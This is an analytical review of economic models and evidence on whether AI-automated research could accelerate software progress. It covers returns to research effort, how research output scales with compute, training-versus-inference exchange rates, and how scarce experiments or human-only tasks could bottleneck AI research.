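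Measuring capability also may not raise r. Ho and Whitfill suggest that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute. If so, using intelligence as the output would lower r, even though each gain in intelligence might help research more. Chan and colleagues add that nobody knows how the returns differ between training efficiency and inference efficiency.

Research input is similarly hard to measure because the boundaries of a field are unclear. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. Counting only language researchers misses that work, but including all vision researchers would count many people whose work has nothing to do with language. Chan and colleagues conclude that the error could go in either direction, depending on whether effort in the omitted fields grew faster or slower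 than in the field being counted.

Ho and Whitfill think estimates of r based on companies are probably too low because they leave out academic research. Staff and compute have likely grown more slowly in universities than at the leading companies, so including academic research would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. They add that the correction might be small, because ideas from outside the companies may be less useful when few outsiders can test whether a method works at the largest scales.

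### Smooth trends and too few observations

Dividing one growth rate by another gives r only if the pace of progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues derive the more general relation by taking logarithms of the idea production function and following them over time:

rate of change of log g_A = λ g_R − β g_A

Here g_A is the growth rate of A. When g_A is constant, the left side is zero and g_A/g_R equals λ/β. If progress is speeding up, the left side is positive and the true r is higher than g_A/g_R, and if progress is slowing down, the true r is lower.

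Suppose β is 1, and both software and effort grow threefold a year, so that the simple ratio is 1. If the logarithmic growth rate of software is rising by 20 percent a year, the true r is about 1.17. If it is falling by 20 percent a year, r is about 0.80. A modest change in pace, hard to detect in the available data, could therefore move r across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the arrival of reasoning models sped up progress. If it did, the simple ratio understates r, unless effort also grew faster than recorded.

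Smooth trends also make it hard to estimate λ and β separately. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ are above 1, which they regard as unrealistic, but they hope the ratio between the two exponents is still informative when their individual values are not. The ratio may be enough to tell whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply. Chan and colleagues' estimate that progress would take 17 months to become ten times as fast therefore relies on individual values that Ho and Whitfill don't trust.

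Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that effort has no effect on progress. They report that often no measure significantly improves the fit, even though hardly anybody believes that λ is zero. The data then can't show which measure is right, so analysts have to choose one on other grounds. As a result, the published intervals for r are too narrow, though the estimates aren't systematically too high or too low.

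Even a correct estimate of r might not apply to a much larger research workforce. As Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Forecasts that add millions of AI researchers at once could therefore overstate early progress, whatever the value of r.

### Experiments that could improve the estimates

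Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already got most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They suggest three kinds:

- **Separating data from algorithms.** Researchers would vary the training data and the algorithm independently and measure how much each contributes. Patel and Han have since done this with small models.
- **Randomising compute.** Researchers would get compute budgets of different sizes at random, and the experiment would compare how much each group improved the software. This would show how much progress depends on compute when the researchers are equally able.
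- **Testing small methods at large scale.** Researchers would develop improvements in small training runs and check whether they still work in much larger ones. If they usually do, a shortage of compute for large experiments would matter less.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well as experimental compute, though they expect this to be expensive. A cheaper version could randomise AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

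The answers would be easy to use. Suppose managers expect 60 percent more progress from doubling both inputs and 25 percent more from doubling only the researchers. The first answer implies a λ of about 0.68. The second implies an elasticity of 0.32 for labour alone, so labour would account for nearly half of research effort (0.32/0.68). These would only be managers' opinions, but companies could later compare them with what happened when budgets changed.

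However, neither the survey nor a short randomised trial would provide an estimate of r. Both measure how the speed of discovery depends on people and compute at today's level of technology, which helps estimate λ. Estimating β also requires knowing how much harder the same percentage improvement becomes as software gets better. An experiment could give teams of equal size and ability the same compute but software from different years, and compare how much they improve it. The teams would have to work without knowledge of later discoveries, which would be hard to arrange with people who know the field.

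AI researchers trained only on older material might avoid that problem, but they would probably also be less capable. Another obstacle is that only a few companies have enough compute to test whether an improvement works in the largest training runs, as Ho and Whitfill note.

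## How research output rises with computing power

When a laboratory doubles its computing power, its research output can grow less than twofold, exactly twofold or more than twofold. The last case is called increasing returns to computation. If output is proportional to Z^p, where Z is computing power, returns are increasing when p is above 1. Doubling computing power multiplies output by 2.8 at p = 1.5 and by 1.4 at p = 0.5.

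Whether returns to computing power are increasing depends on whether output is measured as AI research labour or as the discoveries that labour makes. Labour can grow more than proportionally with computing power while the rate of discovery does not, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

A laboratory has increasing returns to computation if doubling its chips more than doubles its research output. This differs from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips.

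### Deriving the exponent

Extra chips provide more AI labour in two ways, by running more copies of a model and by training a better one. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two in a formula for effective AI labour, from which the exponent follows:

1. AI labour N equals K × C^γ, where K is the inference compute used for research and C is the capability of the model. One percent more capability is worth as much as γ percent more copies.
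2. Capability rises with training compute T as T^ε, so one percent more training compute raises C by ε percent.
3. If the laboratory always divides its total compute Z between the two uses in the same proportions, K and T both grow in proportion to Z.
4. N is therefore proportional to Z × Z^(γε), or Z^(1+γε).

Cunningham and colleagues define C as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because the index rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of training compute. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, which puts ε at about 6.5. Their range for γ is 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point increases the AI labour each copy supplies by 16 to 35 percent. The exponent on compute is then about 2.0 to 3.0, so doubling compute multiplies total AI labour by 3.9 to 7.7.

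The rate of discovery responds much less to compute. With *GATE*'s duplication exponent, λ = 0.4, the rate's exponent on compute is about 0.8 to 1.2. Doubling compute then multiplies the rate by 1.7 to 2.3, so returns could be increasing or decreasing. At λ = 0.75, the exponent would be 1.5 to 2.2, and returns would clearly be increasing. These exponents describe the effect of more compute at today's level of technology, before further ideas become harder to find.

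They also treat AI labour as the whole of research effort. If experiments instead account for two-thirds of effort, and their compute grows in proportion to Z, research effort rises as Z^1.3 to Z^1.7. With λ = 0.4, the exponent for discovery then falls to between 0.5 and 0.7. A strict shortage of experiments could lower it further.

New chips can run more copies almost at once, but the gain in quality has to wait for retraining.

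### The exchange rate between training and inference

The values of γ and ε depend on the scale chosen for capability. If C were the exponential of the index divided by 6.5, ε would be 1 and γ would be between 1 and 2, but the product γε would stay the same. This product is the number of factors of ten of inference compute needed to replace one factor of ten of training compute. If γε is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference compute to do the same work.

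Cunningham and colleagues derive γ from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which estimated that using 10 to 100 times the inference compute can make up for cutting training compute to about a tenth. In orders of magnitude, that is an exchange rate of between 1 and 2, which they divide by 6.5 to get γ. Multiplying γ by ε cancels the 6.5, so an error in that number would not affect the exponent, but an error in the exchange rate would. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their estimate of γ is out of date and combines studies of different tasks and generations of models.

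*Train Once, Deploy Many* (2025), an essay from Epoch AI, derives the same formula without using any scale for capability. It assumes that running twice as many copies doubles output and that training compute can be traded for inference compute at a constant rate. Under these assumptions, output must be proportional to K × T^(γε).

A constant exchange rate sounds implausible, since no amount of inference would make a tiny model useful. But the rate has to hold only while training and inference compute stay in reasonable proportion to each other. Suppose γε is 1, and a laboratory starts with 100 units of each:

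1. It doubles inference to 200 units and runs twice as many copies, so output doubles.
2. It exchanges half of that inference for twice the training. Training is now 200 units, inference is 100 and output is unchanged.
3. It doubles inference again. Both quantities are now 200, and output is four times its starting level.

The ratio of training to inference stayed between one-half and two. The laboratory could repeat these steps for the next doubling, so a narrow range is enough for increasing returns.

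Increasing returns can't continue forever, because every product takes some minimum amount of computation. Epoch AI's example is a token of text, which no computer could generate with less than about one arithmetic operation. Increasing returns keep lowering the compute needed for each unit of output, so they would eventually push it below any such minimum. Training beyond some level may also stop improving performance on a particular task. The exponent of 2 to 3 therefore applies only to a limited, unknown number of doublings.

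The formula also helps to justify the assumption that compute for training and inference both grow with total compute. To get the most labour from a fixed total, a laboratory would devote a share of γε/(1+γε) to training, and this share stays constant as the total grows. At an exchange rate of 1, half the compute goes to training and half to inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses that rate as a simplification, ignoring the "somewhat more than" in Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb.

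If AI systems could manufacture chips, increasing returns would also make the supply of compute grow faster as it expanded. In Epoch AI's toy model of an economy, chips produce more chips, and each doubling of the stock multiplies its growth rate by 2^(γε). But the model assumes that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers.

### How well training and inference replace each other

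Villalobos and Atkinson studied several techniques for exchanging one kind of compute for the other while keeping performance the same. The table gives the changes in compute for each technique, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the exchange rate they imply.

| Technique | Exchange | Implied γε |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller language model on more data | 1.2 more of training saves 0.7 of inference | 0.58 |
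| Pruning, at the largest scale tested | 0.7 more of training saves 1 of inference | 1.43 |
| Tree search in the board game Hex, weak play | 1.6 more of inference saves 1 of training | 1.60 |
| Tree search in Hex, strong play | 1.6 more of training saves 1.1 of inference | 0.69 |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 1.45 more of inference saves 1 of training | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 6 more of inference saves 3 of training | 2.00 |

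Pruning removes the least important connections from a trained network. Tree search examines possible future moves before choosing one. Repeated sampling generates many answers and keeps the best.

Most of these exchanges cover only one or two orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to save only up to two or three orders of magnitude, because similar techniques interfere with one another. Only repeated sampling with easily checked answers had a much wider range, and they had observed this range only in programming and formal mathematics. Answers are also easy to check in some AI research, such as making a program run faster while it still passes its tests, but not in choosing which large training run to attempt.

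A high exchange rate means that inference is a poor substitute for training. Evidence of limits to inference scaling may therefore raise estimates of γε, because those limits make a better-trained model worth more copies of a worse one. Past some point, though, no number of copies of the worse model can do the work, and the formula no longer applies.

The rate also depends on a laboratory's starting balance of training and inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues' range of 1 to 2 comes from using extra inference to reduce training. When extra training reduces inference instead, Villalobos and Atkinson's tenfold reduction for 10 to 100 times the training implies a γε of only 0.5 to 1. This difference would be expected if each kind of compute becomes less useful as a laboratory relies on it more.

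The lower range is more appropriate if developers have already used up the easiest ways to reduce inference compute through extra training. AI labour would then rise as Z^1.5 to Z^2, and with λ = 0.4 the exponent for discovery would be 0.6 to 0.8.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that models have been shrinking by about 40 percent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

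The same analysis gives a newer estimate of the exchange rate. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this reduction as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio of the two token counts is 14.4, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

A larger model uses more compute for each token, so the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute for a single inference rises with the square root of training compute. A model with ten times the training compute would then need 3.2 times as much compute per token. This reduces the 14.4-fold saving in tokens to a 4.6-fold saving in compute, and the exchange rate to about 0.7.

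That correction may be too large for recent models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, but the larger model uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. Using the gpt-oss figures for the correction instead gives an exchange rate of about 1.0. The GPQA comparison is therefore compatible with rates from about 0.7 to 1.2, at or below the lower part of the range that Cunningham and colleagues use. It also compares the best models in each group, which may differ in software as well as training compute.

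Ruiloba Portilla found that performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, though that number generally grew over time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) reports diminishing returns even when inference compute grows exponentially. The value of extra tokens also varied by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each extra token as gpt-oss-20b did, but on another benchmark the smaller model gained more.

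Two theoretical papers suggest why a single exchange rate between training and inference might not hold. In the simplified model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), additional training makes each further attempt at a problem more useful, up to a point, so training is worth more than a constant rate would imply. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra inference can be better than extra training if the task is easy enough and the system can reliably choose among its answers. The advantage of extra inference shrinks as tasks get harder. Research includes both easy and hard tasks, so its average rate could differ from any benchmark's.

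### Reinforcement learning and the cost of longer reasoning

The exchange rate for reinforcement learning may be lower than for pretraining. Toby Ord compared two curves that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. That exchange rate of 0.5 would make AI labour rise as Z^1.5 if reinforcement learning were the only kind of training that laboratories scaled.

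Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often seems the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but questions the size of the difference. OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. In another study, a better reinforcement learning method more than doubled the gain from each increase in training compute, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the gain in Ord's comparison would bring the exchange rate back to 1.

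In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord gives a more conventional figure for pretraining, saying that ten times as much inference is often worth 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. This is again a rate of 1 to 2, but it is not independent support, because one of his two sources is Villalobos and Atkinson.

Longer reasoning also reduces the number of copies a laboratory can run at once, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes. The *GATE* model includes a similar tradeoff, in which extra inference lets AI automate tasks that its training alone would not, but those tasks take a lot of computing power to run on a large scale. An estimate that counts both the better answers from longer reasoning and the full number of copies would therefore overstate AI labour.

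### Direct estimates from computer vision

The derivation above predicts how compute would affect research output if AI systems did the research. Other researchers have estimated how compute affected discovery when people did it.

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2023), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson studied 136 computer vision models for classifying images or locating objects in them. They compared each model's improvement over the usual baseline of its time with the compute used to train it and the ability of its research team. To measure ability, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records.

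With the two tasks combined, the elasticity of progress was 0.145 to 0.176 for compute and 0.278 to 0.298 for research ability. Doubling compute alone would therefore raise the rate of progress by 11 to 13 percent, and doubling both inputs would raise it by 34 to 39 percent.

These numbers are not direct estimates of λ. They compare individual teams, so they largely miss duplication across the field. Research ability also has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, and a different scale could change its elasticity.

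The compute figure also leaves out the experiments that led to the published model, because it measures only that model's training. A larger training run can improve a model's score without any new idea, so part of the 0.145 to 0.176 comes from scale alone. The effect of compute on the discovery of better algorithms could be smaller or larger than this range.

Besiroglu and colleagues use the ratio of the two elasticities to calculate how a cost-minimising laboratory would divide its budget. Compute would account for 29 to 44 percent, depending on the task and the statistical model, whereas equipment accounts for roughly 3 to 20 percent in most American science and engineering. The larger share matters for long-run growth because an economy can accumulate computers faster than it can add scientists. More productive research raises income, and some of that income buys more computers for research.

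Their growth model expresses this feedback in a formula. Let a be the elasticity of discovery with respect to capital and b its elasticity with respect to labour. Steady productivity growth is then

growth = (a + b)/(β − a) × growth of the workforce

A larger *a* raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. Besiroglu and colleagues set *b* to 0.4 and *β* to 0.5, and choose *a* to match compute's estimated share of research budgets. If all research became as dependent on capital as computer vision, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, compared with an average of 1.2 percent from 1948 to 2021.

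The projection depends heavily on values that don't come from the computer vision data. Assuming that the workforce grows by 1 percent a year gives the published result. Using the estimated elasticities for both inputs, instead of keeping b at 0.4, lowers projected growth to between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, barely above the historical average.

The paper's β of 0.5 is also far below the economy-wide estimates. At that value, raising capital's share of research spending from 10 to 34 percent more than doubles growth, but with a β of 2, the same change would raise growth by only about half. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that AI research relies heavily on compute than that its methods would double economic growth.

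### Longer records and an informal estimate

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that over several decades of AI research, computing resources doubled about every two years, but the annual numbers of papers and patents doubled only every ten. They explain the difference with a production function in which output is proportional to compute^0.2 × labour^0.8. If labour and general productivity stay constant, doubling compute every two years doubles output every ten.

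Douglas and Verstyuk inferred the 0.2 exponent from the share of income that American research organisations do not spend on employees, not from how research responded to compute. They also assumed, without testing, that the two exponents add up to 1, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. Their model follows papers and patents fairly well, but these are smooth trends that several combinations of exponents could fit.

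The result also depends on how output is measured. Measures based on AI benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than measures based on papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power may have grown, although their estimate of compute holds that share constant. As evidence, they note that the chip company Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

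Thompson, Ge and Manso found roughly linear gains from exponential growth in computing power, which is consistent with an ε of 6.5. The ECI also rises linearly when compute grows exponentially, and only the exponential of the index is a power function of compute. Their result shows that performance depended on compute, but it does not provide an exponent for research without a way to convert performance into research labour.

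Ryan Greenblatt made a more direct but much less formal estimate. He judged, from his own guesses and answers to some poll questions, that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted to having a tenth of their compute. If progress is proportional to compute^p, then 10^p = 2.5, so p is about 0.4. He assumed that the exponents for compute and labour add up to 1, which gives labour an exponent of 0.6.

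The estimated exponent for compute is sensitive to small changes in the answer. If a tenfold cut in compute slowed research by a factor of 2, the exponent would be 0.3, and if it slowed research by a factor of 3, the exponent would be 0.48. The estimate may also not apply to increases in compute, because researchers might find it easier to adapt to a tenth of their chips than to make good use of ten times as many, or the reverse.

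Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.6 applies to researchers who work faster. Adding researchers increases output less because they duplicate some of each other's work, so he raises their number to the power 0.7. The exponent for headcount is therefore 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42.

### Putting AI labour into the estimates

In all three production functions, compute and human labour are separate inputs. If AI systems could do all the human researchers' work, compute would also supply the labour. One can then replace labour with a power of compute from Z^2 to Z^3, the range derived from Cunningham and colleagues' values. With Z^2, for example, the exponent on compute in Greenblatt's function becomes 0.4 + 0.42 × 2 = 1.24.

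| Source | Compute exponent | Labour exponent | Compute exponent if AI supplies the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

Two of the estimates show increasing returns to compute alone when the researchers are AIs, but none do when they are human. The size of the effect with AI researchers depends mostly on the labour exponent. Douglas and Verstyuk get the highest result because they assume a labour exponent of 0.8, which allows for no duplicated work. Only Besiroglu and colleagues estimated both exponents from data on research output, and their figures give increasing returns only near the top of the range.

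A lower exchange rate would weaken the case further. If γε is between 0.5 and 1, the exponent is about 0.6 to 0.8 using Besiroglu and colleagues' figures and about 1.0 to 1.2 using Greenblatt's. The evidence supports increasing returns in the supply of AI labour fairly well over a few orders of magnitude, since they require only a positive exchange rate, but increasing returns in discovery depend on a labour exponent that researchers have so far mostly assumed.

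## Whether experiments or human-only tasks hold AI research back

If compute and labour each have a constant exponent, doubling the number of researchers always raises output by the same percentage, however few experiments the laboratory can run. That is hard to believe of a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and no new chips, because most of the AI researchers might be waiting for experiments to finish or for decisions that only people can make.

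Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and five for running experiments, and the two can't overlap. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half days, so the team completes 1.8 times as many projects. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes five days, so output doubles. Adding AI researchers can't raise it further unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

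Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory uses σ percent more compute per worker. The usual formula with a constant σ is

R = [w E^ρ + (1−w) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, E is experimental compute and L is research labour, all equal to 1 at the start. The weight w is the initial elasticity of research effort with respect to experimental compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and R approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ). In the ten-day project, σ and w are both 0.5. When σ is 1, the formula has constant exponents and R has no ceiling.

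The table shows research effort relative to its starting level when experimental compute stays fixed. It sets w to 0.5, the value used in Forethought's rough research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
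| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

The ceiling on how far research could speed up depends on both σ and w, which reflects how scarce experiments are today. With σ at 0.83, the ceiling is about 8 if w is two-thirds, roughly compute's share of research spending, and about 98 if w is 0.4, Ryan Greenblatt's informal estimate.

Acceleration can also stop long before research effort reaches the ceiling. With experiments fixed, progress accelerates only while r times the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is above 1. That elasticity starts at 0.5 in the table and falls as labour grows. If r is 3 and σ is 0.83, the product drops below 1 once labour has grown 32-fold. By then, research effort has risen only about fourfold, compared with a ceiling of 32 times its starting level.

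### Estimating σ from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. If the companies minimised their costs, their response reveals σ:

ln(E/L) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is about 0.5. σ is above 1 if companies spend a larger share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper relative to wages.

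Much of the data required guesswork. The headcounts include staff who do no research. DeepMind and OpenAI published total staff costs for some years, but Whitfill and Wu estimated the other wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They used cloud companies' rental rates as compute prices.

Experimental compute is the weakest of the measurements. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute and assumed that experiments used a third as much in every company and every year. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Josh You estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, though the two estimates may define training differently. An error in the assumed ratio could bias σ only if the true ratio changed.

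Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways. The first uses experimental compute as the input. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, which is proportional to experimental compute divided by training compute. Each such experiment takes more compute as models grow.

| Data or method | σ, compute as the input | σ, frontier-scale experiments as the input |
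|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimates of σ conflict. If σ is 2.58, AI labour could replace experimental compute quite easily. The other estimate, −0.10, is below the model's minimum of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. If σ is zero, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so more AI researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

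The disagreement arises because compute got cheaper while frontier-scale experiments got more expensive. Companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. If the research input is measured as compute, they bought much more of something whose price had fallen, which suggests that it replaces labour easily. If it is measured as frontier-scale experiments, they spent relatively more on something whose price had risen, which suggests that labour couldn't replace it.

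The second estimate is weak because Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute at a third of training compute, so the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes in their data. Once the regression controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in headcount. An estimate near zero therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount barely varied with the relative price of compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that assuming this fixed ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong.

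The first estimate has problems too. Controlling for training compute changes it completely, which should not happen if compute is the right input. There are only 27 observations, so I don't think either estimate should change anyone's view of σ much.

### What σ means for acceleration

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when software progress would accelerate on fixed chips if AI systems could do all the researchers' work. In terms of λ, β and r, their conditions are:

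- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple case without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research effort must be above 1. With a share of one-third, r must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that proportional improvements get easier to find as software advances.

The last condition follows from the ceiling on research effort. Once effort is close to that ceiling, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), which falls as A rises if β is positive. If β is negative, even a fixed number of human researchers would produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 nearly rules out self-sustaining acceleration.

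### Better software also makes experiments cheaper

These conditions hold the supply of experiments fixed, but research doesn't need compute for its own sake. Forethought points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The ceiling then rises along with A:

1. Let E be the chips used for experiments and K the chips that run AI researchers. Better software multiplies the output of both, so research effort is F(A×E, A×K).
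2. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so this equals A × F(E, K).
3. E and K are fixed, so research effort is proportional to A.
4. As in the simple case without experiments, progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

A low σ matters much less if both inputs improve together. But experiments consist largely of training, while AI researchers need inference, and training and inference may not become more efficient at the same rate. Suppose each 1 percent gain in A provides 1 percent more AI researchers but only q percent more experiments, with q below 1. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as A^q, so progress accelerates only if q × r is above 1. With r = 1.5, for example, q must be above two-thirds.

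Anyone making this reply can't simply use the existing estimates of r, because the compute needed per experiment was falling in the past too. The earlier index, with compute as two-thirds of research effort, gave an r of 1.02 for threefold software progress a year. If better algorithms also each year tripled the number of experiments a chip could run, research effort grew much faster than that calculation assumes, and r falls to about 0.61. On these figures, progress still wouldn't accelerate, even though reducing the compute per experiment removes the ceiling.

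The estimate of σ also changes if software makes each experiment cheaper. The effective price of compute has then fallen more than chip prices have, so the companies responded to it less strongly than it seemed. Adjusting the price of compute for this lowers Whitfill and Wu's first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.10. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but the estimate is now below 1 instead of above it, and it isn't statistically distinguishable from 1.

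A sceptic can respond that only experiments near the scale of the largest models count. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better software doesn't increase the number of these experiments, because it makes them and the full training run more efficient by the same factor.

Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that limited compute for experiments will hold AI research back. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. Second, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. If progress had depended on that number, it should have slowed, but Forethought argues that it did not.

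The historical argument is good evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence against a milder shortage of experiments, because the number of researchers also grew quickly over that period, which may have made up for some of the missing experiments. Some of the largest measured gains also came from methods that work better at larger scale, so growth in compute may itself have kept progress going.

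Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments changes neither their estimate of σ nor their conditions. If researchers can always learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size, they have a thousand times as many experiments from the start. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep raising the ceiling.

### Is manufacturing a good guide?

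Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the argument about bottlenecks relied mostly on estimates from other industries. Forethought quotes Epoch AI citing Oberfield and Raval (2014), who found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and capital, that implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought puts the usual range of economic estimates for σ at about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace, but gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

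Most estimates measure what happens soon after a change in the supply of labour. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them at first, but over the years its managers can redesign production to use more labour. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks, in which case the long-run estimates would be the relevant ones. However, reorganisation only helps if there is a way to do the research with fewer experiments.

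The data also cover a narrow range. Forethought says that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in such studies, whereas a forecast of AI research may have to cover labour growing by a factor of thousands. The ceilings are therefore unreliable, and could be too high or too low.

Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, human talent alone could take research slightly past the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate. But the sample is small, and the researchers were guessing about a situation none of them has seen.

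Finally, AI developers can improve their systems in several ways, such as collecting better data or building better software around a model, so if one requires too much compute, they can turn to another. Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because it finds the limits on progress implied by lower values implausible. With a σ of 0.71, for example, progress could become only about six times as fast, even with unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers.

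On this view, compute would not hold research back much until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. That seems somewhat optimistic. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort 32-fold when σ is 1 but only 10-fold when σ is 0.83. Forethought itself tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

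### Tasks that only people can do

Even with unlimited experiments, work that AI can't do could hold research back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Aghion, Jones and Jones built a growth model in which output requires many different tasks and one task cannot easily replace another (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1). As machines improve at the tasks they can do, those tasks become cheap, and the remaining ones take up a growing share of total cost. Growth then depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth can still explode in the model if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

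Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks weak links and calculate how much they limit output. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of total cost, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise GDP by only 2 percent. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

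If AI took over a much larger share of research and became infinitely productive at 90 percent of the work, measured by cost, the formula gives a 2.7-fold increase in output at a σ of 0.3 and a 10-fold increase at 0.5. These figures assume that nothing else changes, which is too pessimistic for a laboratory, because researchers can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If that puts ten times as many people on each remaining task, the increases become 27-fold and 100-fold, so the last 10 percent of the work still limits output, but at a rather high level.

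Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In one version, machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, and annual growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. Whether AI can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for 75 years in this version. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

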